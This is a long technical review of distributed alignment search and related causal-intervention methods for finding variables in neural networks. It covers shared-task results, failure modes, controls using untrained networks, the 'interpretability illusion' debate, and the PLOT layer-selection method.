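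An IIA of 70% at layer 7 could mean that X+Y fits most inputs well and others badly. To find out, the team tested swaps between inputs and assigned each input to whichever causal model fitted it. Some inputs might go to the model that adds X and Y first, others to the model that keeps Z separate, and the rest to the trivial model. When high accuracy was required, these combinations covered more inputs than any single non-trivial model.

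The results are clearer on a second task, which uses short logical expressions. At layer 10, no single model could account for more than half of the 64 possible inputs at 100% IIA, but one combination of two models accounted for 75% of the inputs and another for 88%. When the required IIA was lowered to 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so combining models no longer helped.

The assignment of inputs to models uses the same swaps that measure its success, which favours the combined models. There is also no rule for predicting which inputs belong to which model. Still, the assignment offers a plausible reason for mediocre scores in the middle layers, where the network may have reached different stages of the calculation on different inputs. In that case, no single layer is best for X+Y on all inputs, and picking the layer with the highest average will give the wrong layer for some inputs.

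### Two extensions from a shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition based on MIB. Only one team entered the variable track, with two extensions of DAS. Both change how DAS learns a subspace but still choose the layer with a sweep.

The simpler one, called "orthogonal", passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other, called "non-linear", first sends them through a small network with two learned matrices, W₁ and W₂:

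output = tanh(W₂ GeLU(W₁x)),

where GeLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative numbers. This lets training mix the coordinates in ways that a rotation can't.

The table shows the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The team did not submit every combination.

| Network, task and variable | Random subspace | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, RAVEL, continent | 62 (62) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
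| Llama 3.1, RAVEL, country | 51 (51) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Llama 3.1, RAVEL, language | 56 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Llama 3.1, object colours, answer position | 33 (33) | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Qwen-2.5, object colours, answer position | 33 (33) | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Qwen-2.5, object colours, answer token | 7 (18) | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |

The gains are largest on RAVEL. For a city's country, ordinary DAS beats a random subspace by 13 points at the best layer, and both extensions roughly double that lead. On multiple-choice questions they add only a few points, and the orthogonal version does not improve results on the carry. The extra matrices in the non-linear version seem to contribute little, since tanh alone does about as well.

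Arad and colleagues caution that non-linear methods can be flexible enough to learn a variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. But they also write that the small network is active only during training. If the final swap uses the rotation alone, the scores may be higher because a better linear subspace already existed and ordinary DAS failed to find it. One could check this by starting ordinary DAS from the new rotations and seeing whether it reaches a lower loss than from random ones.

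## When the search misses a variable the network uses

If ordinary DAS missed better subspaces on RAVEL, it may sometimes miss an entire variable. A low score can't prove that it has, because the network may not use that variable. To show that DAS missed a variable, researchers first need independent evidence that the network uses it.

### How to know that a variable is present

The most reliable evidence comes from networks deliberately built to contain a known variable. Compilers can turn a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows where every intermediate value is. Training can achieve something similar. Mueller and colleagues used the method behind InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known algorithms, to train a six-layer network to identify who receives something in a sentence by following a procedure chosen in advance.

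They used this network to test methods for finding a network's important connections. One method, which swaps the value on each connection in turn, did very well on GPT-2 for the same task. On the planted network it did worse than a random ranking of the connections (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). This failure would have been hard to notice without a known answer. They report no DAS results for the planted network. Running DAS on many such networks would measure how often it misses a variable, although planted variables may be tidier than the ones networks learn.

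The architecture can also guarantee that information passes through a particular place. A recurrent network reads its input step by step and keeps only one vector, its state, between steps. If its answers are always right, the state must contain whatever the later steps need from the earlier ones, though that information may not have a subspace to itself. Transformers rarely guarantee even the location, because attention lets a later token draw on every earlier one.

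A successful full-vector swap shows that a site influences the answer and contains the relevant information, mixed with everything else in the vector, but a failed swap does not rule out that the information is there. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. At the last token, full-vector swaps could not cleanly transfer the starting day alone, because the number of days reaches that token first and is transferred too. DAS transferred the starting day with over 95% accuracy just before the feedforward step of layer 18.

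Finally, another method may score higher than DAS at the same site. This shows that DAS missed a subspace that is better by that score, but a flawed score can give misleading results for both methods.

### A network that has to carry

Chang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to add two 4-bit binary numbers. It reads one pair of bits at a time, from right to left, and has a state of 16 numbers. After each step it outputs one digit of the sum, and at the end it also outputs the final carry. It gets all 256 possible additions right.

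After the first step of 0001 + 0001 and 0001 + 0000, all the remaining bits are zeros in both sums, yet the next digit must be 1 in the first sum and 0 in the second. Only the state can account for this difference, so it must contain the carry. The same reasoning applies to the next two carries.

The table gives the average IIA for these three carries. Pairs where the carry should change and pairs where it shouldn't get equal weight, so a swap that does nothing scores 50%. The last column shows how much of the distance from 50% to 100% each search covered.

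| What the search could swap | IIA | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of original neurons | 79.2% ± 2.3 | 58% |
| Principal components | 93.6% ± 2.8 | 87% |
| A learned subspace (DAS) | 99.1% ± 0.7 | 98% |

A researcher who had searched only the original neurons might have concluded that the network carries only some of the time. That search combined at most four blocks of neighbouring neurons, so another group might do better. With 16 neurons there are only 65,535 groups per state, so a computer could test them all. For the middle carry, one run of the search swapped the entire state. This also replaces the digit that the network reads from that state, which should stay the same under the causal model.

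Swapping the first carry is a strict test because it can create a combination the network has never encountered. Two bits can add up to 0, 1 or 2, so a digit of 1 never occurs together with a carry of 1. But if the base starts with 1+0 and the source with 1+1, a correct swap has to produce that combination. Since 99.1% is an average over three carries, none of them can have averaged below about 97%. DAS therefore found a carry that the later steps could use even in unfamiliar states.

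DAS had favourable conditions on the adder. A subspace of a 16-dimensional state has at most 8 × 8 = 64 free parameters, and Chang and colleagues trained on 3,328 pairs, or 52 per parameter. In Gemma-2, by contrast, there were hundreds of parameters per pair. The adder shows that DAS can find a variable that must exist, but we can infer little from it about how often DAS fails in a transformer.

### When masking beats DAS

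In transformers, the best available check is often a comparison with masking. In the DAS formula, a mask is a matrix Q whose columns each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the mask selects principal components instead, the columns are the selected components. DAS could learn any of these matrices, so with the same site, subspace size and training pairs, its lowest possible loss is no higher than the loss of any all-or-nothing mask.

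If masking still scores higher, either gradient descent did not reach the best rotation or the rotation overfitted the training pairs. In both cases, DAS missed a subspace within its search space.

The table compares the methods on three variables. The carry scores are best-layer scores from MIB. The others are averages over five repeats by Chang and colleagues, who chose each method's layer using separate pairs.

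| Network and variable | DAS | Masking, original coordinates | Masking, principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, carry | 35% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1, carry | 65% | 58% | 56% |
| Gemma-2, answer token | 87.0% | 66.1% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-2, answer position | 92.2% | 78.8% | 77.0% |

The answer token is the clearest miss. Masking leads by 7.4 points, about five times the standard error of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

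Subspace size does not explain the gap either. In the repeat where masking used 246 components, the nearest size for DAS was k=256, but the ten extra dimensions need not hurt. The 200 training pairs give 200 difference vectors between source and base, which span at most 200 of Gemma-2's 2,304 dimensions. Extending the subspace in a direction perpendicular to all of these vectors does not change the results on the training pairs.

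For the same reason, a subspace with k=256 can contain all 200 difference vectors. Swapping that subspace then has exactly the same effect as a full-vector swap on every training pair. Full-vector swaps at layer 24 scored at least 96.5% on the selection pairs. If they did as well on the training pairs, DAS could have reached the same score on those pairs at that layer.

In the same repeat, DAS did best on the selection pairs at layer 20, while masking did best on them at layer 23. DAS had searched both layers, so the difference in best layer is part of its failure.

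Overfitting remains the most likely explanation, but the training settings may also have contributed, since all these runs used a single learning rate. On the same type of question, Mueller and colleagues trained DAS on about 300 examples with a learning rate ten times as high and reached 97% at the best layer. However, their scoring was more lenient because it accepted any output that contained the right letter after a space, while Chang and colleagues required that letter to be the most likely next token.

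DAS scores lower than masking on the answer token, but nobody would conclude from its score of 87% that the token is absent. On the answer position, masking scores 13 to 15 points lower than DAS. A researcher who used only one of the methods would have underestimated one of the two variables.

### What the carry scores measure

Masking also beats DAS on the carry in Gemma-2, by 43% to 35%, but this comparison is not fair. Mueller and colleagues fixed k at 16 for DAS but let masking select any number of coordinates, and a mask with hundreds of coordinates may have no equivalent among 16-dimensional subspaces. They also note that they did not tune any of the methods exhaustively.

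DAS also trained only briefly, since one pass through about 30,000 pairs in batches of 256 gives about 117 updates. But on the questions about object colours, DAS reached 93% for the answer position and 97% for the answer token in Gemma-2 after roughly 38 updates. Too little training is therefore a possible explanation, but not an obvious one.

The bigger problem is that a high score on this task does not necessarily indicate a carry variable. Half of MIB's pairs are random, and the other half target the carry by changing it while keeping other things fixed. In one targeted pair, the base is 17+75 = 92 and the source is 11+71 = 82. Changing the base's carry from 1 to 0 makes the causal model's answer 82. This is also the source's answer, so a swap that copies the whole sum passes the test.

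Copying the whole sum almost always gives the wrong answer on random pairs, so a swap that copies it on every pair would score about 50% overall. The best full-vector swap in Llama 3.1 scored close to that, at 45%. A swap that worked on every targeted pair and changed nothing on random ones would score about 75%. DAS reached 65% in Llama 3.1, and because this is between 50% and 75%, it does not require a carry variable.

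Mueller and colleagues found this pattern when they separated the two types of pairs. DAS appeared to find the carry at Llama's last token in the middle layers on targeted pairs, but it failed completely on random pairs. They concluded that the subspace probably holds the tens digit of the answer.

They describe the Gemma-2 results as no better than chance, so masking's lead over DAS in that network is not evidence that DAS missed a carry. They think the two networks differ because Llama 3.1 encodes a multi-digit number as one token, while Gemma-2 encodes each digit separately.

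### A network may use a different procedure

Mueller and colleagues suggest that these networks may have no carry variable. Work by Feucht and colleagues on the same Llama model supports this. They gave the model sums such as "17+25=" and used DAS to look for the two numbers and their total at the last token. Their causal model adds the numbers in one step, without a carry. The IIA for the total reached about 100% immediately after layer 18.

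They then examined how Llama stores the total and found that it represents numbers as angles on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so 17 is at 61.2° and 25 is at 90°. The angles add up to 151.2°, the position of 42. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36° and the total is at 72°, the position of 2. This gives the last digit of 42 without carrying.

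Within the feedforward step of layer 18, addition depends mostly on just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced Llama's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that step to zero left it at 86%. The circles may not be the whole mechanism, because the team had to make the signal ten times as strong to change Llama's answers reliably.

If Llama adds like this, we would expect a low score for the carry. Changing 42 to 32 means turning the circle with period 100 back by 36°, but a swap can only replace the base's angle with the source's. If the source is 30+47, the swap brings over the angle for 77. On MIB's targeted pairs, the swap happens to give the right answer because the source's total differs from the base's by exactly 10. This would produce the success on targeted pairs and failure on random ones that Mueller and colleagues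 saw.

The explanation combines two studies with different prompts, since MIB uses six wordings for its sums. But it would be easy to test by using DAS to search for the total instead of the carry on MIB's own pairs. A 16-dimensional subspace should be enough, because six circles need at most 12 dimensions.

### A causal model may lack a variable

A causal model can also be nearly right but too coarse. *Bucketing the Good Apples* detects this by sorting inputs. For a given alignment, it links two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the answer the causal model predicts. It then looks for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long, so the search starts from the inputs with the most links and adds others one by one.

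In the first experiment, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. The causal model had a single variable, the final answer. DAS found an almost perfect alignment for it at the end of the prompt, but also found one with an IIA of about 78% at an earlier token in layer 7.

Sorting the inputs into two groups explained the 78%. "A and B" was always true in one group and always false in the other, where the answer therefore depended only on C. The earlier site apparently held only C.

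A short calculation supports this. Suppose the swap transfers only C. If C is true in the source, the answer after the swap is true, as predicted. If C is false, the result is right only when base and source agree on "A and B", which is true for a quarter of inputs. The expected IIA is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.81.

This is close to the 78% that DAS achieved. More random starts or a longer search would hardly have raised the score, because the site did not contain the rest of the answer. When the team added "A and B" as a variable, DAS found an almost perfect alignment for it at a later token. Repeating the procedure on a weaker alignment for "A and B" then revealed A as a separate variable.

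### A mechanism may apply only to some inputs

The second experiment used a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesised variable was the relevant statement's position in the list. Full-vector swaps at layer 15 of Gemma-2 transferred this position well for statements near the beginning or end of the list, but poorly for those in the middle. Only 24% of input pairs had a link.

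This test involved no rotation, so local optima and overfitting cannot explain the low overall score. Gemma-2 seems to use position for some statements and something else for others. Keeping only the first three statements and the last one raised the IIA to 90%. A classifier using features of Gemma-2's activations selected inputs with an IIA of 98%, measured on inputs outside the sample used for sorting.

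The third experiment is less convincing. The team used multi-task DAS to search Llama 3.1 for a representation of a city's language, but the alignment reached only 14.3% on new examples. Sorting produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* interprets this as a subspace that captures a few major languages but not language in general.

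If both cities are English-speaking, swapping the language should change nothing, so a swap that has no effect would also score nearly 100% within each group and fail between them. The 98% is therefore not evidence that the subspace contains information about language. The search may simply have failed. The same problem affects one of the groups in the logic experiment, because the answer is always true when "A and B" is true. The group where "A and B" is false is informative, since C still varies there.

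### Variables in several places, or in a curved form

A network may store a variable at more than one site. Suppose two tokens each hold a copy of the carry, and later layers add 1 only if the average of the copies is above 0.5. If the carry is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, swapping one copy gives an average of exactly 0.5, and the answer does not change. Each site then looks unused when tested separately, although swapping both copies together would change the answer.

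One version of Chang and colleagues' method can combine parts of several layers. For the answer position in Gemma-2, it averaged 76.4%, the same as a version limited to one layer. In the adder, combining several steps scored 90.0%, below the 93.6% from one state per carry. These results give no sign that the variables need several layers or steps, but the larger search is also harder, and on Gemma-2 it covered only the last token.

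A rotation can also fail because a variable has no linear subspace of its own. For example, a variable might be true whenever two coordinates have the same sign. Swapping one coordinate transfers the variable only some of the time, and swapping both also transfers everything else they contain. Mueller and colleagues mention that the carry might use an "onion" code, which distinguishes values by a vector's size as well as its direction.

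DAS can handle a variable arranged in a circle because the circle lies in a plane, whose values DAS can swap. This is how it could recover Llama's totals. For other non-linear codes, researchers need a more flexible transformation than a rotation.

### An order of checks after a low score

The checks below begin with those that require no further training.

1. Score the pairs where the variable should change separately from those where it shouldn't. Then compare both scores with those of a swap that does nothing and a swap that copies the source's whole answer. This would have exposed the problems with the carry and with the English-speaking cities.
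2. Compare the scores on training pairs and new pairs. A large gap points to overfitting, which calls for more training pairs or a smaller k. If both scores are low, the cause lies elsewhere.
3. Swap full vectors at every layer and token. If no single swap affects the answer, try several sites together. If a swap works but also changes other things, the variable may be there in mixed form, and DAS is worth repeating at that site.
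4. Sort the inputs by whether swaps succeed, counting only pairs in which the variable differs. A clear group suggests a missing variable or a mechanism that applies to some inputs only. Without one, the failures may come from the search.
5. Run DAS with the same settings on a variable that is known to be present, such as the total at the last token in the addition task. If this also fails, the settings are probably at fault.
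6. Try masking at the same site, with a similar subspace size. If it scores higher on new pairs, compare the training losses. A lower loss for masking means that gradient descent stopped too early or got stuck. A lower loss for DAS means that it overfitted.
7. Test other causal models at the same sites. If the total scores 100% where the carry scored 65%, the network probably adds without carrying.
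8. Consider a non-linear code only after these checks, and run the same method on an untrained network as a control. If a flexible method finds the variable there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence that the network uses the variable.

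## More flexible searches and alignments that mean nothing

A more flexible search can recover variables that a narrower one misses, but it can also fit variables that the network never computes. DAS chooses a swap only because it gives the right answers on the training pairs, and with a vast number of swaps to choose from, some may do so by accident. The most direct way to measure this is to run the same search on a network that has learned nothing.

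### Searching networks with random weights

Geiger and colleagues did this in 2023 with the equality task. They froze networks with random weights, which were right only half the time, and varied the width of the hidden layers with the input fixed at 16 numbers. In small networks DAS scored no better than guessing, but the score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* (2026), a short replication study, reports a score of 64% for a layer 256 times as wide as the input, which would be 4,096 neurons.

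Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. A score of 64% is far below the near-perfect scores on the trained network, but it means that 50% is too low a baseline for a wide layer. Such a layer computes thousands of arbitrary functions of its input, and a rotation can probably combine the few that happen to correlate with the answer.

Wu and colleagues tried Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights, using the price-tagging task. The network got almost every question wrong. After they trained the alignment, IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%. At the sites near 66%, the swap made "yes" or "no" more likely regardless of which was correct. The team could also make the network favour "dog" and "give" instead.

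These alignments dropped to 0% on all the tests with changed prompts, which the alignments in Alpaca had passed. They also dropped to 0% on a second LLaMA with different random weights. The second result is less informative, because there is no reason to expect even a genuine alignment to work in a network with unrelated weights.

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* tested an untrained BERT on the sentence pairs with negation, which the 2023 DAS paper had not done. It swapped 256 dimensions per variable at layer 9. On the trained network, three random starts gave 87%, 89% and 95%. The study then replaced BERT's weights with random ones from the top down, and separately tried meaningless causal models on the trained network.

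| Network | Causal model | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Correct | 95% |
| Final classifier random | Correct | 95% |
| Classifier and layer 11 random | Correct | 68% |
| Classifier and layers 9 to 11 random | Correct | 55% |
| Classifier and layers 7 to 11 random | Correct | 35% |
| All weights random | Correct | 39% |
| Trained | Correct, but with shuffled answers | 51% |
| Trained | Two random yes-or-no variables | 50% |

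The scores below 50% look odd, because a network that always gives the same answer should get half the pairs right. They would make sense if the study computed IIA as an F1 score averaged over the two labels, since always giving the same answer would then score 33%. On either measure, DAS found no alignment in the fully random network.

The 68% is less reassuring. With a random layer 11, BERT can no longer do the task, but its lower layers still contain useful information, and the search apparently found a way to pass some of it through the random weights to the output. A fully random network may therefore be too easy a control, because it lacks information that a flexible search could exploit.

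With shuffled answers, no method could beat 50% on new pairs, so the training loss is more informative. It ended almost nine times as high as for the correct causal model, which suggests that the rotation could not memorise the 24,000 training pairs. However, both meaningless models are obviously wrong, as the study acknowledges. Plausible alternatives are harder to rule out. In the 2023 experiment, a causal model that stores only one of the two words reached 96% at the same layer.

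### Swaps that use an inactive pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an alignment can also mislead in a trained network, even with a perfect score on new inputs. A swap changes the answer only if the swapped direction differs between base and source and affects the output. These properties can come from separate directions. A "disconnected" direction changes with the variable but has no effect on later layers, while a "dormant" direction could affect later layers but stays constant on real inputs. A direction halfway between them has both properties.

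Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the number. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, we swap along the diagonal between the first two neurons, Q = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source minus the base is (4, 0, 4), and its component along Q is (2, 2, 0). The swap therefore changes the neurons from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's number, although h₃ still holds the base's number.

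The swap gives the right output for every pair, including pairs where the number stays the same, so more training data or a stricter test set would not reveal a problem.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that later heads read it. The feedforward step of layer 8 lies between them and contributes almost nothing. It has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected from its output.

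They used DAS to learn one direction among these neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows the percentage by which a swap narrows the gap between the two names' scores, and the IIA. A narrowing of more than 100% means the swap reverses the preference.

| What the swap replaces | Gap narrowed by | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward step: all neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Feedforward step: learned direction | 47% | 4% |
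| Feedforward step: learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: full vector | 124% | 55% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 141% | 75% |
| Residual stream: learned direction without the part that three key later heads ignore | 128% | 63% |

In the feedforward step, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping all the neurons slightly strengthens the original answer. The corresponding changes in the residual stream make little difference.

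The test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording, so overfitting does not explain the result. The training data also included pairs in which the position stays the same. When the team gave the feedforward step random weights, DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. The direction therefore depends on where the step is in the network, not on anything the step has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any feedforward step between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream. If they are right, extending a search from the residual stream to the feedforward neurons adds many sites where it could find a false alignment.

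### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reproduced the main results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feedforward step, but interpreted them differently from Makelov et al.

They read 4% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 does the task with about 92% accuracy. They also distrust the other measure, because a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the gap but hardly changes the behaviour. This is a fair warning, but GPT-2's gap was much larger. The right name was on average about 33 times as likely as the other, and narrowing that gap by 47% leaves it only about six times as likely. Makelov and colleagues argue that this matters because several parts of the network contribute to the answer, and three such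 contributions together would change it. Still, an analyst who selected sites by IIA would have dismissed this one.

The reply's objection to a second experiment is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed facts in GPT-2 XL, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to produce one fixed answer and would probably fail on any other pair.

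Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. They apply it to h₃ in the copying network, which both sides regard as a correct choice. After they remove the disconnected part of this direction, the swap from the earlier example gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. But they leave the remaining direction shorter than length 1, so the formula no longer performs a true swap. Restoring its length brings the output back to 5. The misleading diagonal also gives 5, because the network has a single output, so removing the disconnected part leaves the same direction in both cases. The test cannot distinguish the two directions here, so the example neither supports nor refutes it.

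A deeper objection is that the copying network can be described in more than one way. After a rotation of the first two neurons, the same calculation reads

x − x + x = x.

The first two terms normally cancel, and swapping only the first gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Described this way, the diagonal holds a real copy of x that another part of the network cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are arbitrary in this small network. They consider exact cancellation unlikely in GPT-2, especially because random weights produce the same effect, and they treat feedforward steps and attention heads as meaningful units.

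The remaining disagreement is therefore about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about the network's geometry that an interpretability method should be able to find. Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to describe what the network does when nobody intervenes, so a normally inactive pathway does not qualify. Their standard is usually the relevant one for someone searching for a variable.

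### Activations outside the natural range

In the copying network, h₂ is zero on every real input, but the swap sets it to 2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how often interventions create such unnatural states. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1. A swap can combine the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. With enough pairs, some swaps will produce points outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes.

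The paper also measured the effect in practice. Boundless DAS and two other kinds of intervention all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

An alignment can be true even if testing it produces states outside the natural range. A change has no effect on the answer if later layers do not use it. Some unnatural states are necessary, as in the binary adder from the previous section, where a correct swap sometimes has to combine a digit and a carry that never occur together. An unnatural state is harmful when it activates a pathway that real inputs do not use, or changes behaviour that the test does not measure.

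As a partial remedy, the paper adds a training penalty that keeps swapped vectors closer to natural ones. In the Boundless DAS experiment, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. When two rotations have the same IIA, the one whose swapped vectors stay closer to natural activations is safer.

### Replacing the rotation with a non-linear map

When a rotation fails, the variable may have a non-linear form. Geiger and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an invertible non-linear network could then replace the rotation, though they expected it to be hard to train. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that such maps can succeed far too easily. They prove that, with no limit on the map's complexity, any causal model of a task perfectly matches any network that meets five conditions:

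1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different vectors, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some vector exists that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the causal model.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain why this is possible. If every input has its own vector, an unlimited map can identify each input from its vector and place any function of that input in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the map can convert the result into a vector that produces the required answer. It then acts as a lookup table and performs the computation that the causal model attributes to the network.

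The theorem does not establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. On the equality task, rotations again scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, while a non-linear map scored close to 100% in all three. When the network had random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

They then used Pythia, a family of language models, to look for a variable that records which of two names appears again later in the sentence. The non-linear map reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with full training. The largest could do it only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed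 the model's accuracy on the task.

The maps worked on unseen test sentences but failed when those sentences used names absent from the training data. They had presumably learned something about particular names rather than a general rule.

These results make a successful non-linear search harder to interpret. If a rotation scores 50% at a site and a non-linear map scores 100%, the network may hold the variable in a non-linear form, or the map may have computed it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They suggest using rotations where there is reason to expect a linear code, and otherwise making some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. One practical approach is to increase the complexity in steps and compare the trained and untrained networks at each step. Once both score 100%, the score is not evidence of what training has produced.

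### Controls for a wider search

An untrained network is a useful control only if it is searched in the same way as the trained one, with the same layers, tokens, subspace sizes and number of random starts. The best score on the trained network should then exceed the best score on the untrained one, not just chance. The BERT results suggest a stricter control, which keeps the trained lower layers and randomizes only the weights above the site.

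Using a random subspace of the same size as a control, as in the Alpaca experiment, takes less compute because it requires no training. But this control does not measure how much a search can gain by fitting the training pairs, so it cannot replace the control that uses an untrained network.

Test inputs should differ from the training inputs in whatever the search could have memorised. Testing the non-linear maps on new sentences did not reveal memorisation until the names were also new. Changing the prompts, as was done for Alpaca, tests for other shortcuts.

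Here too, pairs on which the variable should not change need a separate score, because an average can hide a swap that always pushes towards the same answer. For instance, a swap that always produces "yes" is right on every pair where "yes" is correct and wrong on all the others. If two thirds of the correct answers are "yes", it averages 67%, which can look respectable.

The diagonal in the copying network would pass the last two controls, so an alignment that scores well also needs a check inside the network. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, because every earlier update at a token has to pass through it. At other sites, the analyst can swap the full vector and see whether the effect survives. In GPT-2's feedforward step, it did not. That failure suggests a false find but doesn't prove one, since a full-vector swap can also fail because it transfers other information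 along with the variable. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction and repeating the swap helps distinguish the two explanations.

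## Reducing the cost of searching across layers

Repeating a search on an untrained network doubles the computation, and a single search is already expensive because it usually covers every layer. Chang and colleagues timed one on Gemma-2 2B, which has 26 layers. They looked for the answer position and the answer token in multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and tried ten subspace sizes at every layer:

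2 variables × 26 layers × 10 sizes = 520 rotations.

The search took 510 minutes on an A40 GPU, or about 59 seconds per rotation. It covered only the last token of the prompt and trained each rotation once. The table shows how long wider searches would take at the same speed.

| Tokens searched | Random starts | Rotations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 520 | 8.5 hours |
| 2 | 1 | 1,040 | 17 hours |
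| 2 | 3 | 3,120 | 51 hours |
| 40 | 3 | 62,400 | 42 days |

*Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of grammar in language models, trained DAS at every token position and every layer, with five random starts each. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), another grammar study, limited the compute for a similar sweep by fixing the subspace size at 1 and training each direction for only 80 steps. One dimension is reasonable for its yes-or-no variable but may be too few for a variable with many values, such as the answer token. Learning only k columns of the rotation matrix reduces the compute for each run but not the number of runs.

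### Choosing a layer before training

Chang and colleagues' method, PLOT (progressive localization via optimal transport), chooses one layer per variable before anyone trains a rotation. On Gemma-2 it works like this:

1. Swap the full vector at each of the 26 layers on 200 training pairs, and record how the output changes.
2. Use the causal model to work out how the output should change when each variable is swapped.
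3. Match the variables to the layers whose recorded changes are most similar.
4. Take the six best-matching layers for each variable, test full-vector swaps there on 200 new pairs, and keep the layer with the highest IIA.
5. Train DAS at that layer only, with all ten subspace sizes.

One of their examples shows how the expected changes tell the two variables apart. The base question asks for the colour of a banana and lists A. red, B. blue, C. yellow and D. green, so the answer is C. There are three kinds of source:

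| Source | Source's own answer | Expected after swapping the position | Expected after swapping the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours reordered, "yellow" now second | B | B | B |
| New letters H, T, P, X, "yellow" still third | P | C | P |
| New letters, and "yellow" now second | T | B | T |

If the colours are only reordered, both variables predict the same answer, so these sources cannot distinguish them. The other two kinds can.

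For each layer, PLOT records how the swap changes the network's scores for the 26 capital letters. For each variable, it records +1 for the letter that should become the answer and −1 for the letter that it replaces. It averages the changes over each kind of source, centres and rescales the averages, and joins them into a list of 78 numbers. The cost of matching variable i to layer j is the squared distance between their lists, u and v:

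c(i, j) = ‖uᵢ − vⱼ‖².

### Matching by optimal transport

Optimal transport is the problem of shipping goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost. In PLOT, the variables are the suppliers and the layers are the customers. With two variables and 26 layers, each variable ships half of the goods and each layer receives 1/26. PLOT looks for the shipments Π that minimise

Σ Π(i, j) c(i, j) + ε × (penalty for departing from an even spread).

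The penalty makes the problem quick to solve, and a larger ε spreads the shipments more evenly. If a large share of a variable's shipments goes to a layer, PLOT treats that layer as a good match for the variable.

This standard version assigns every layer its full share, even if swaps there have no effect. Chang and colleagues therefore also use "unbalanced" transport, in which a layer can receive more or less than its share, with a penalty of strength β for the difference. All of the variables' mass must still be transported.

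The next table gives an invented example with four layers, ε = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The percentages show the share of each variable's goods that goes to each layer.

| | Early layer A | Early layer B | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for answer position | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Cost for answer token | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Standard transport, position | 40% | 27% | 32% | 1% |
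| Standard transport, token | 10% | 23% | 18% | 49% |
| Unbalanced transport, position | 8% | 5% | 77% | 10% |
| Unbalanced transport, token | 0% | 1% | 8% | 90% |

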